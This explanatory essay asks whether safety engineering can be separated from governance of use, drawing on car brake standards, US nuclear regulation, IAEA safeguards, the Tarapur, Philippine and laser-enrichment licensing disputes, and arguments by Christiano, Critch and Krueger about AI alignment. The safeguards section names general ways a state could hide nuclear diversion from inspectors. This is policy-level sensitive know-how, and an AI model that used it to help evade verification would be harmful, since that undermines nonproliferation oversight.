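# Separating technical safety from control over use: nuclear power, cars, cryptography and AI

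## What it means to separate safety engineering from control over use

Technical safety is engineering that keeps a technology from causing harm through accident, malfunction or unintended behavior. Use governance is the rules and institutions that determine who may have or use a technology, and for what purposes. For a nuclear reactor, technical safety includes designing it to prevent meltdowns, while use governance includes inspecting it to check whether anyone has diverted its fuel to weapons. Institutional separation means handling the two through different organizations, laws or professions, and governments have tried versions of it with nuclear power, cars and cryptography.

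This kind of separation matters for AI because some researchers rely on it. They try to make AI systems do what their operators intend, and leave decisions about who should operate the systems, and for what purposes, to governments, courts and company policy. The case for this approach rests partly on facts about AI and partly on a claim about institutions, and older technologies provide evidence on that claim.

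### Brakes and speed limits

A car's brakes are a matter of technical safety, and the speed limit is a matter of use governance. In the United States a federal regulation, *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lays down how well the brakes must work. A test driver brings the car to 100 km/h on a nearly level track with a specified grip, then presses the pedal with no more than 500 newtons of force, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. The driver makes six stops with the car fully loaded and six with it nearly empty. At least one stop in each set must take no more than 70 meters. For lower test speeds a formula gives the limit:

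S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

Here S is the stopping distance in meters and V is the speed in km/h. The first term is the distance the car travels in a little over a third of a second, roughly the time the brakes need to take hold. The second grows with the square of the speed, as the car's kinetic energy does. The formula allows 20 meters at 50 km/h and 70 meters at 100 km/h. Manufacturers must also allow for broken parts, so a car with its antilock system disconnected must still stop from 100 km/h within 85 meters.

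None of this depends on where the driver is going or whether the driver should be on the road. The tests also cover speeds above the legal limit. A car that can exceed 125 km/h is tested again at 80 percent of its top speed, up to 160 km/h, which is well above the limit on nearly any American road.

A speed limit addresses a danger that brake tests don't cover. A car with faultless brakes can still kill a child outside a school at 100 km/h, because it needs 70 meters to stop. Someone has to set a limit for that street by weighing the child's safety against everyone's travel time, and brake measurements can't settle that choice. Someone also has to enforce the limit, which is often harder. Enforcement can be weak because the task is difficult or because legislators prefer it weak. The Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises the US Congress, reported that virtually all drivers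 speed at times and that speeding figured in a quarter of the country's traffic deaths in 2018. Police officers can't stop everyone, and some die making roadside stops. Cameras enforce limits cheaply and save lives, but Congress barred states from spending federal highway money on them outside school zones.

### Organizations, laws and professions

For cars in the United States, the clearest division between safety engineering and control over use is between federal and state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets vehicle standards and checks that manufacturers comply, while the states license drivers and write and enforce traffic law. Federal law also limits the states' power to set their own vehicle standards. NHTSA's *AV FactSheet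 Model State Policy* describes the same division and lists recalls of defective vehicles as a federal responsibility.

A single agency can work on both safety engineering and use. NHTSA writes the brake standard, but it also runs programs aimed at driver behavior and spends two-thirds of its budget on state traffic safety programs, including law enforcement and the courts. It has no authority over ordinary drivers, so the federal government uses funding to influence state laws instead. According to the Congressional Research Service, 47 states adopted mandatory motorcycle helmet laws in the early 1970s under threat of losing part of their federal highway funds. Congress then repealed the penalty, and many states repealed their laws.

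For trucks that cross state lines, however, the federal government regulates both the vehicle and the driver, because interstate commerce is a federal matter. It even limits how many hours a driver may drive in a day.

Safety engineering and control over use also usually require different training. NHTSA's guidance document *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* lists the states' highway safety tasks. Most of them, including driver education and testing, licensing, law enforcement and emergency services, call for skills other than engineering. But the list also includes highway design, and good road design reduces misbehavior by drivers. An engineer who puts traffic-calming measures outside a school is controlling how people use their cars.

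Whether safety and use are separate for cars therefore depends on the kind of separation meant. Merging two agencies would not merge the laws they administer, and a statute that separates the two jobs does not stop one engineer from doing both.

### The split between regulator and promoter

In nuclear law, "separation" usually means separating the regulator from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, rather than separating safety engineering from control over use. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) obliges each party to keep its nuclear regulator's functions effectively separate from those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy." Such rules are meant to prevent conflicts of interest, because an agency whose job is to make an industry grow has a motive to go easy on it. The United States made this kind of split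 in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

A country could honor that article in full, with a fearless and well-funded regulator, and still have nobody checking where its plutonium goes. The convention's objectives concern accidents and radiation at civil power plants. Looking for diversion to weapons is the business of nuclear safeguards, meaning the accounting, monitoring and inspection that check whether nuclear material has gone to that purpose. The reverse could happen too: a single ministry might promote reactors and regulate them, in breach of the convention, while outside inspectors account for every kilogram of fuel. (The treaty's word "utilization" invites confusion here. It covers running plants for energy, and has nothing to do with choosing between peaceful and military purposes.)

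Separating technical safety from control over use limits the questions that safety engineers have to judge. It differs from making them independent of the technology's promoters, which protects their judgment from financial and political pressure.

### The division-of-labor argument

The division-of-labor argument is the claim that engineers may concentrate on technical safety because other institutions will govern use. It rests on three premises:

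1. Engineers can specify safe behavior without settling which uses are permitted.
2. Some other institution can govern use.
3. The engineers' design choices do not make that institution's task harder.

A braking standard can specify safe behavior without settling permitted uses, since the 70-meter stopping distance applies to an ambulance and a getaway car alike. But safety standards can still include assumptions about the user. Standard No. 135 requires a foot control for the brakes, which presupposes a human driver. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed separate requirements for automated cars with no manual controls, though the proposal leaves the stopping distances unchanged, as the trade publication Automotive Testing Technology International reported. According to a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, at the University of Edinburgh, technical experts designed seat belts and crash-test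 dummies around the average male body, and the resulting cars kill women at much higher rates. Both cases show that engineers need to know who will use a product, but the premise would fail only if engineers also had to decide who may use it, which neither case shows.

Another reason to keep the specification narrow is practical. *Risk of What*, a paper on the scope of AI safety, argues that taking on systemic harms as such would overextend safety engineering, because existing methods for identifying and evaluating risks would not work for them. It also favors widening the scope to include psychological harms, so accepting a boundary does not settle where it should be. The problem may be more basic for AI models, since researchers dispute whether safety is a property of a model at all.

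The premise that another institution can govern use is ambiguous. "Can" might mean that some body has the legal authority to govern use, that it could do so in practice, or that it will. American states have had legal authority over speeding for generations, but drivers still speed. An engineer who relies on an institution that doesn't exist yet is also predicting that someone will set it up.

The claim that design does not burden the institution governing use is easy to overlook, because a product can burden a regulator without having any defect. A manufacturer who sells a car capable of 250 km/h gives the traffic police more to do, however good the brakes. David Krueger's talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* makes a version of this point about AI, which Krueger calls the "ditch of danger." Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes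 useful, and the incentive to deploy it becomes very strong before it is trustworthy. Partial progress on alignment could then leave whoever governs use with more systems to oversee and less time to do it. Krueger adds that alignment does not settle who holds power, since systems that answer to their developers would concentrate power to an extreme degree, while systems that answer to their users might bring something closer to anarchy.

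Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, stated the narrow focus clearly in a 2019 talk, *AI alignment landscape*. Christiano presented "intent alignment," the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants, as one part of a larger project of "making AI go well." Coping with AI's effects on the world, which most people would call policy or governance, was a separate part, and Christiano worked on intent alignment. The talk supports only the claim that the two problems can be separated. It described a research field before general-purpose chatbots reached the public, and it did not promise that anyone would solve the other problems. Andrew Critch's *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) disputes the reassurance that a technical researcher might take from this division. "There are no technical advances in AI that are safe per se," Critch writes,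 arguing that an AI system that obeys its user will help that user build an unsafe system, and that tools for understanding a model's internals also speed up AI development.

A defender can grant these examples and still reply that an AI system outside anyone's control would be worse than one in the wrong hands, so alignment work helps on balance. Whether that is right depends on how likely each danger is and how far alignment work changes the odds. A defender who argues this way can no longer claim that the work is beneficial whatever happens outside the laboratory. Critch demands that researchers form an explicit picture of who will apply their results and how, not that they stop. The division of labor was supposed to spare them from having to form that picture.

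### Three tests

Three questions make it possible to compare technologies as different as reactors and ciphers. One is whether each side did its job, meaning that engineers made the technology reliably safe in operation and the institutions in charge of use controlled it. Outcomes are weaker evidence of this than they seem. US traffic deaths held at around 42,000 a year from 1985 to 2007, even though deaths per mile driven fell by more than half. Deaths then dropped sharply between 2007 and 2009, but the Congressional Research Service attributed part of that drop to a weak economy. Even when safety improves, it is hard to tell which side deserves the credit, since a seat belt saves a life only if an engineer has fitted it and the passenger has buckled it. The evidence that matters is about the work itself, such as what the rules required, whether anyone enforced them and what changed as a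 result.

Another question is whether any serious harm occurred that neither side had the duty or power to prevent, or that each side thought was the other's concern. A crash that an officer should have prevented by stopping a speeding driver does not qualify, because the officer had that job and failed at it. Responsibility for a car's top speed, however, could be missed in this way. Standard No. 135 bases its test speed on the car's top speed but does not limit that top speed. A speed limit restricts how fast people may drive without restricting how fast a car can go. Neither rule determines how fast an ordinary car should be able to go, though another rule might.

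It also matters whether rules about use are built into the design. Federal rules have capped truckers' driving hours for decades to keep exhausted people off the road, but drivers kept their own paper logs and could easily hide violations, which surveys found to be common. Since December 2017, most of them have had to use an electronic device that records their hours. The limit on hours stayed the same, but the device now helps enforce it. Livestock haulers objected that they could hardly run their businesses under the new requirement, although they were in substance objecting to complying with the old rule. Congress gave them a temporary reprieve. Moving a rule into equipment may make enforcement better or worse, and the public may or may not want it, but whoever designs the equipment takes on part of the job of governing use.

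## How reactor safety and nonproliferation came under separate institutions

In 1946 a board of five consultants to the US State Department proposed that one international body should both develop nuclear power and keep its materials out of bombs. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Its proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, is named after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that received it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board.

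In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded that national promises not to build bombs, checked by inspectors, could not work by themselves, although many people then shared the idea. Much of the process of making nuclear fuel is the same as that of making bomb material, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onward. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Capable people would not want such work, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task." An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the technology, and its staff would struggle to search for types of factory they did not know about.

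The board instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do everything else under license. The board called an activity "dangerous" if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, such as obtaining the raw material, and "safe" if it could not contribute to a bomb whatever its operator wanted. These terms did not cover accidents such as meltdowns. Some power reactors would count as safe under light supervision, but their fuel would have to come from the Authority's plants, which would generate about as much power as the reactors. The Authority would therefore have owned about half of any large nuclear power industry.

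The scheme depended on uranium being a control point, a scarce input through which someone can observe or refuse use of a technology. The board admitted the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Its case for a single owner is also relevant to the division-of-labor argument, because the board thought only people who developed the technology would know enough to police it.

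### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only at the end, once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted to ban nuclear weapons first and establish controls afterward.

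Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union compromised. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

A milder enforcement clause would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system. Forty years later, Gromyko said that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb and understood that Truman would not give up the American one. The plan's defeat is therefore weak evidence about whether a single owner could have done both jobs.

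### One commission with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology within the United States, which it exercised through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress let private companies in with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, mostly because officials feared losing prestige to the Soviet Union in civilian nuclear power, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Under the new act, the AEC was responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

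The AEC regulated companies through licenses. A utility needed a permit to build a reactor and a license to run it, and the same staff wrote the rules on reactor operators and on safeguarding fissionable material. The AEC therefore oversaw both technical safety and control over use, but it was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said he worried that "unnecessary regulation" would end the industry before it got started. Soon afterward the AEC let a group of utilities start building an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, even though its own expert safety committee had reservations.

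For its first ten years, the 1954 act also required the government to own all weapons-usable material. Congress removed that requirement in 1964 (notes to the statute, GovInfo, 2010), and the government then had to rely on licenses to control material it no longer owned.

### An international agency with both roles

President Eisenhower called for sharing the peaceful benefits of atomic energy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The speech was not legally binding, but it led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose founding Statute opened for signature in 1956.

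Consecutive clauses of the IAEA Statute give the agency the roles of running nuclear safeguards and setting safety standards. On projects that the agency assists, the same inspectors are to check compliance with both. The agency may also examine a reactor's design to make sure that it serves no military purpose, meets health and safety standards and allows effective safeguards. If a government refuses to correct a violation, the agency can withdraw its help and report the matter to the Security Council. However, these powers apply only to projects that the agency assists and activities that governments ask it to oversee.

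Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA nuclear safeguards, as Nuclear News (2016) explains, but the treaty has no equivalent article on reactor safety. The IAEA remained responsible for both safeguards and safety, but most governments now had a legal duty to admit its safeguards inspectors and no matching duty to follow its safety standards. The five states that had tested weapons before 1967 are exempt from the safeguards requirement, though all five now voluntarily accept safeguards at some facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

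### India's test and two American laws

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers had no system for inspecting the reactor. India described the test as a peaceful explosion. According to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (Martinez, 2002), the test turned the spread of nuclear weapons from a side issue into a central one for American foreign policy.

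Congress broke up the AEC five months after India's test, though because of the agency's conflict of interest as promoter and regulator, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) own history, and not because of the test. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the two agencies it created opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research.

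The 1974 act gave the NRC responsibility for both safety and some control over use. The NRC had duties concerning theft and sabotage of nuclear material (text of the act at CustomsMobile), and it licensed exports of reactors and fuel. But it treated the two subjects differently. In a 1976 case about fuel for India's Tarapur plant, it held that export licenses depended on American defense and security, and that the plant's safety was not for a US agency to judge (Environmental Law Reporter, *Environmentalists Attack NRC's Nuclear Fuel Export Licensing*, 1976).

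The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 gave the State Department a formal role in each export decision. Under *42 USC 2155*, as published by OpenJurist, the NRC may not license the export of a reactor or its fuel until the Secretary of State reports that the executive branch finds no threat to American security. The Commerce Department controls other exports that could help someone make a nuclear explosive. The act binds American exporters, but it influences other countries only to the extent that they need American supplies. That influence was already shrinking, since the Soviet Union had begun offering enriched uranium with "no strings attached" in 1970, as Martinez notes. Members of Congress warned that the United States would lose its influence if it imposed strict rules.

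Reactor safety got a comparable treaty only in 1994, when the Convention on Nuclear Safety was adopted, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention is binding, but it has no international inspectors or penalties. Governments report on their own plants and review one another's reports, and each country remains responsible for the safety of the plants on its territory.

### How nuclear safeguards work

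Nuclear safeguards follow an annual cycle, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. They start with a declaration in which a government tells the agency what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how each facility works. The government must send preliminary information on a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, according to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary.

The agency then checks the accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each part of a facility, it compares what the books imply should be there with what is there:

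Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

At most reactors, checking that no nuclear material is missing is largely a matter of counting, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies. It is much harder at a plant that handles powders and liquids, where some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. If such a plant processed 1,600 kilograms of plutonium a year and could measure it only to within half a percent, the uncertainty would be 8 kilograms.

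The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent is the isotope uranium-235, the significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity.

IAEA safeguards are also meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material before a state can make it into a bomb. The IAEA Safeguards Glossary estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium in used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months.

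Between visits, the agency relies on tamper-proof seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved fuel. During visits, inspectors count and measure material, take samples, and compare the results with the records. They usually give between a day and a week's notice of a routine inspection, so Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) calls the visits hardly "surprising." A government could use that time to hide a theft. The glossary lists concealment methods including dummy fuel assemblies, false records, and material borrowed from another plant until the inspectors leave.

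The significant quantity is a planning figure, not the minimum needed for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, based on different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Member governments already underfund the agency, so the level of assurance depends partly on its budget.

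Inspectors cannot find undeclared nuclear material just by checking a government's records. Iraq had accepted safeguards, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret weapons program there. The IAEA responded with reforms that led in 1997 to a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency now tries to verify that declarations are complete as well as correct, though it needs a state's consent to use the protocol's powers.

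### Why the two fields grew apart

The early AEC safety staff worried about physical hazards, such as how radiation changes metals and how water reacts with uranium, and they began their reviews with data that the utility supplied. A nuclear safeguards inspector, by contrast, has to consider that the government supplying the data may have falsified them. Protection against sabotage, which the field calls nuclear security, falls between the two because it deals with an adversary who tries to cause an accident. Governments generally want to stop saboteurs, so they can treat this work as an extension of safety. The IAEA covers safety and security in one glossary, which TermCoord's *IAEA Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) describes, and keeps a separate one for nuclear safeguards.

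Governments also had different reasons to accept outside oversight of reactor safety and of weapons programs. Each government has its own motive to prevent a meltdown on its territory, and most preferred to regulate their plants themselves. But a government cannot reassure its rivals that it has no weapons program by inspecting itself. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, which weakened the case for treating safety as a national matter, but the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety still left it largely to national governments.

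Reactor safety and nonproliferation called for different experts and different levels of secrecy. Safety engineers benefit from publishing failures because other operators can then fix the same faults. Publishing an inspection schedule would help anyone planning a theft, and the IAEA keeps its inspection plan for each country internal. Export decisions also drew on intelligence. Before ruling on the Indian fuel, the NRC received classified briefings and submissions from several agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency.

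### How the separation performed

Safety regulators and nuclear safeguards both have mixed records. Regulators failed to prevent the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, all of which fell within their responsibilities. Safeguards have worked better on declared material than on secret programs, and their conclusions can be narrower than they sound. For 2024 the IAEA found that the items under its safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly has them, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because the inspectors' mandate in those countries covers only particular items.

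Defenders of civilian nuclear power often point out that bomb programs rarely start from power plants. A framework that the US Department of Energy published for a task force on proliferation resistance concedes that civilian facilities can make weapons material, but says that "most if not all" nuclear-armed states used dedicated facilities instead of diverting material from power plants under nuclear safeguards. That claim doesn't cover CIRUS, a research reactor that had no safeguards inspections. It also doesn't cover the spread of know-how, such as the centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from Europe's civilian nuclear industry and Pakistan used in its enrichment program. The framework does acknowledge attempts to divert material from research facilities and the use of civilian programs as cover. The pattern also doesn't show how much inspections prevented diversion from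 power plants, because states may simply have found dedicated facilities easier.

Inspectors also need a government's cooperation. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. They later returned to some undamaged facilities, but at the end of 2025 they still could not visit the bombed enrichment plants or verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency last estimated that stock at about 440 kilograms, enough for roughly ten significant quantities.

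CIRUS is the clearest case of a harm that neither set of institutions covered. India could make plutonium in the reactor without a malfunction, so better safety engineering would not have helped, and no inspector had the authority to follow the material. American policy on reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used fuel, had a similar gap. According to Martinez, Presidents Nixon and Ford generally handled reprocessing at home and the spread of weapons abroad as separate issues, although Ford changed course late in the 1976 campaign. Jimmy Carter treated them as one problem and in 1977 indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States.

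Rules about use now affect reactor design too. Inspectors need places to mount cameras and a way to count fuel, and a wall that shields workers from radiation can also block a camera's view. Designers can move that wall cheaply before it is built, but only if they know what the inspectors will need to see. The 1956 Statute already let the IAEA examine designs on its own projects for both safety and nuclear safeguards. The agency now encourages designers of new reactors to consider safety, security and nuclear safeguards together from the start, and an article in the IAEA Bulletin (2022) discusses designing facilities with nuclear safeguards in mind.

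## Three licensing disputes that tested the nuclear boundary

The NRC licenses nuclear plants in the United States and nuclear exports, so it has repeatedly had to decide which questions about a reactor or its fuel it should answer itself. It did so in disputes over fuel for an Indian power station, a reactor for the Philippines and a new method of enriching uranium in the United States. In all three, it left some of the questions to the president and executive departments.

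### Fuel for Tarapur

The United States had agreed to supply all the fuel for India's Tarapur power station, and India had agreed to use no other fuel there. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then required buyers of American nuclear fuel to accept "full-scope" safeguards, meaning international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities and not only of the plant that received the fuel. India refused, but the act allowed a grace period for exporters who applied before September 10, 1979 and reasonably planned a first shipment before March 10, 1980.

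The act split the decision between the NRC and the president. Wilkey and Robinson (1981) describe the procedure in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the court ruling on the Philippine reactor. An exporter applies to the NRC, and several departments study the application and send the NRC a recommendation. The NRC must then decide for itself whether the export meets the conditions in the statute. If the NRC can't find that the export meets them, it may refer the application to the president. The president can authorize the export anyway, after determining that withholding it would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger the country's defense and security. Congress then has sixty days to block the shipment.

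An export that fails the NRC's test can still pass the president's, because the NRC asks whether the export meets a list of conditions, while the president asks whether refusing it would do serious damage.

In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission split 2–2 on a license to export 7,638 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to India, and President Carter authorized the export a week later. Carter (1978) told Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India* that refusal would undermine the effort to persuade India to accept full-scope nuclear safeguards. He also expressed "the highest confidence" that India would use the fuel only at Tarapur and not for explosives, although a similar promise had not prevented India's 1974 nuclear test.

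In May 1980 the NRC refused to license another 39,718 kilograms. The two applications, from September 1978 and August 1979, predated the cutoff, but the NRC concluded that they did not qualify for the grace period. The full-scope condition therefore applied, and India did not meet it. The State Department disagreed with the NRC about the grace period. The NRC added that its decision "should not be read as a recommendation one way or the other."

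Carter released the fuel in June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980), he sided with the State Department on the dates but based the order on the president's separate test. Some of the reasons for the order concerned nonproliferation. If the United States stopped supplying fuel, India could claim that the Americans had broken the agreement and that it was free to extract plutonium from the fuel it already had. Other reasons, such as strengthening ties with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, had little to do with nonproliferation. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipment, but the Senate narrowly let it go ahead.

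The 1978 shipment did not achieve what Carter had hoped, since India still rejected full-scope safeguards two years later. But it was clear who had made each decision and why. The NRC applied a legal condition, the president took responsibility for overriding the result, and Congress could overrule him. None of them was deciding whether Tarapur was safe for the people living near it, a question the NRC had set aside in 1976.

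### A reactor near Subic Bay

In 1974 the Philippines' state-owned power company agreed to buy a 620-megawatt reactor from the American manufacturer Westinghouse. The site, Napot Point on the island of Luzon, was in a seismically active area, about 12 miles from the US naval base at Subic Bay and 40 miles from Clark Air Force Base. The two bases together housed 32,000 American service members.

The executive branch recommended exporting the reactor in December 1977, but a few weeks later the State Department asked the NRC to wait while it studied the site and alleged improprieties in the contract. The Philippine nuclear regulator consulted the IAEA and a special commission, and in September 1979 the executive branch recommended the export again. Construction had continued meanwhile, using materials that needed no NRC license.

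The NRC approved the reactor export to the Philippines on May 6, 1980, ten days before it refused the fuel for Tarapur. It judged that even a meltdown would have very little effect on American territory or on the global commons, such as the oceans. It declined to consider the risks to people in the Philippines, reasoning that it had no jurisdiction over them because American statutes normally cover only conduct or effects inside the United States, and that the Philippine government was responsible for its own people's safety. It could have studied the risk to American troops, but it left that to the executive branch.

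Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, who voted for this result, argued that a reactor's safety depends heavily on its managers and operators, whom the NRC could not assess abroad. Commissioner Peter Bradford, who voted against the license, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, writing that the United States should at least give advice at the start on the site, the design and the Philippine regulatory system, because it would have so little influence once the plant was running. He thought such a review need be no more intrusive than the nonproliferation reviews that treaties already required, and that it would justify refusing an export only in the most extraordinary case.

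Environmental groups sued, arguing that an accident could cripple the nearby bases, so the NRC had to study conditions at the site before it could find the export compatible with America's "common defense and security." The NRC replied that Congress had used that phrase to refer to nonproliferation, and that the agency could rely on the executive branch's judgment in the rare case where an accident abroad might affect American defense.

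The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the license in March 1981, as the Philippine government had urged. Judge Malcolm Wilkey reasoned that Congress wanted the United States to be a reliable supplier, because buyers would otherwise turn to "less responsible" ones and nuclear weapons would spread more easily. The NRC could therefore defer to the executive branch. Wilkey also found that environmental law did not require a study of effects that fell entirely inside another country, partly because requiring one would interfere with the president's conduct of foreign relations. Judge Spottswood Robinson agreed with the result in a separate opinion.

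Wilkey expected American safety standards to "naturally be built in" to American exports. That is more plausible for a reactor's design than for its location, which had been one of the State Department's concerns. The NRC expected the Philippine government to protect Filipinos, but that government also owned the company buying the reactor.

The plant never ran. It was essentially complete when Ferdinand Marcos fell from power in 1986, and Corazon Aquino's government decided not to operate it after the Chernobyl accident that year. The Philippines made the final decision, as the NRC had said the receiving country should, but only after paying for the plant.

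### The petition on laser enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent. Commercial plants now raise the proportion by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. A newer Australian method, SILEX, uses lasers tuned to add energy to one isotope and not the other, so that operators can separate the two (World Nuclear News, *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant*, 2026). General Electric acquired the rights to SILEX in 2006, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and its venture Global Laser Enrichment later applied to build a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina.

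In a letter that Common Dreams (2009) published, a group of arms control experts asked for a study of the "demonstration effect", the possibility that licensing laser enrichment in the United States would increase the risk of proliferation elsewhere.

In November 2010 the American Physical Society, a professional body for physicists, petitioned the NRC to change its licensing rules. It wanted every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing plant to submit an assessment of the proliferation risks. Its arguments appear in the NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), the notice in which the agency replied. The physicists' main complaint was that facts relevant to proliferation were scattered across a license application and "never synthesized." An application could satisfy every rule on guards, accounting and secrecy while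 nobody answered questions such as these:

- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
- Could someone build and run such a plant without detection?
- Does the technology need unusual parts whose purchase would give a secret plant away?

The society pointed out that Global Laser Enrichment had already commissioned an assessment for its own purposes, without revealing secrets or delaying the project. It also suggested that NRC staff could review such assessments together with other federal agencies.

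The NRC licensed the Wilmington plant in September 2012, while the petition was still pending, and denied the petition the following June. Nearly all of the 2,389 commenters had supported the change, most of them by form email.

The NRC's first reason was that companies lack the intelligence information needed to judge which countries might want a technology and how they might get it. It also held that the State Department and other agencies were responsible for nonproliferation policy, and that a domestic licensing case was the wrong place to make it. Finally, it said its existing rules were enough. They already required companies to guard their plants, account for nuclear material and protect classified designs, and inspectors checked that no plant enriched uranium beyond its licensed limit.

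The point about intelligence is a good objection to letting companies write the assessments, but not to having assessments at all, because the government could write them. One commenter noted that the Department of Energy had written one in 1999 for a proposal to treat spent fuel, weighing three technical and four policy factors.

The NRC's reply on secret plants is less convincing. It pointed to the size of the Wilmington project, which would need nearly 100 acres and a main building of about 600,000 square feet. But the physicists worried about copies built elsewhere, and a copy meant for weapons could be far smaller. The plant the company now plans in Kentucky would have a capacity of 6 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. Turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 5,000 units. A secret plant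 that did this once a year would need less than a thousandth of the Kentucky plant's capacity.

The NRC said it did not consider whether a license might have a demonstration effect by showing other countries that a technology works. It likewise refused to consider whether denying a license might send the technology abroad. Both were questions of national policy, and the NRC saw its job as applying rules to an application.

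The NRC added that the executive branch had already considered the risks of SILEX. The State Department, with the NRC's help, had prepared a proliferation assessment to support the 1999 decision to import the technology from Australia. But that assessment concerned an agreement between two governments, and the NRC acknowledged in the same notice that such assessments do not address domestic licensing. The assessment was also more than a decade old when the NRC licensed a commercial plant.

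### The Paducah license

Global Laser Enrichment never built the Wilmington plant. It applied instead to build one in Paducah, Kentucky, beside a closed government enrichment plant where the Department of Energy stores depleted uranium. The company wants to re-enrich that uranium.

By then the technology was closer to commercial use. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that the features that attract the industry, such as smaller plants that use less electricity, also raise concern about proliferation. Classification makes the plants harder to inspect. In 2013 the NRC was still working out with the Department of Energy whether the IAEA could inspect a laser plant effectively without learning its secrets. The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* reports that the US list of facilities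 open to IAEA safeguards excluded the company's laser development and testing areas.

In May 2026 the environmental group Kentucky Resources Council and a local resident named Michael McVicker each asked for a hearing on the Paducah application. The council focused mainly on the sale of the depleted uranium rather than on proliferation, arguing that the Department of Energy probably had no legal authority to sell it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had raised the same doubt in 2008 and 2022. NRC staff replied in a filing (NRC, 2026) that they knew of no "need or authority" to settle what another department could sell.

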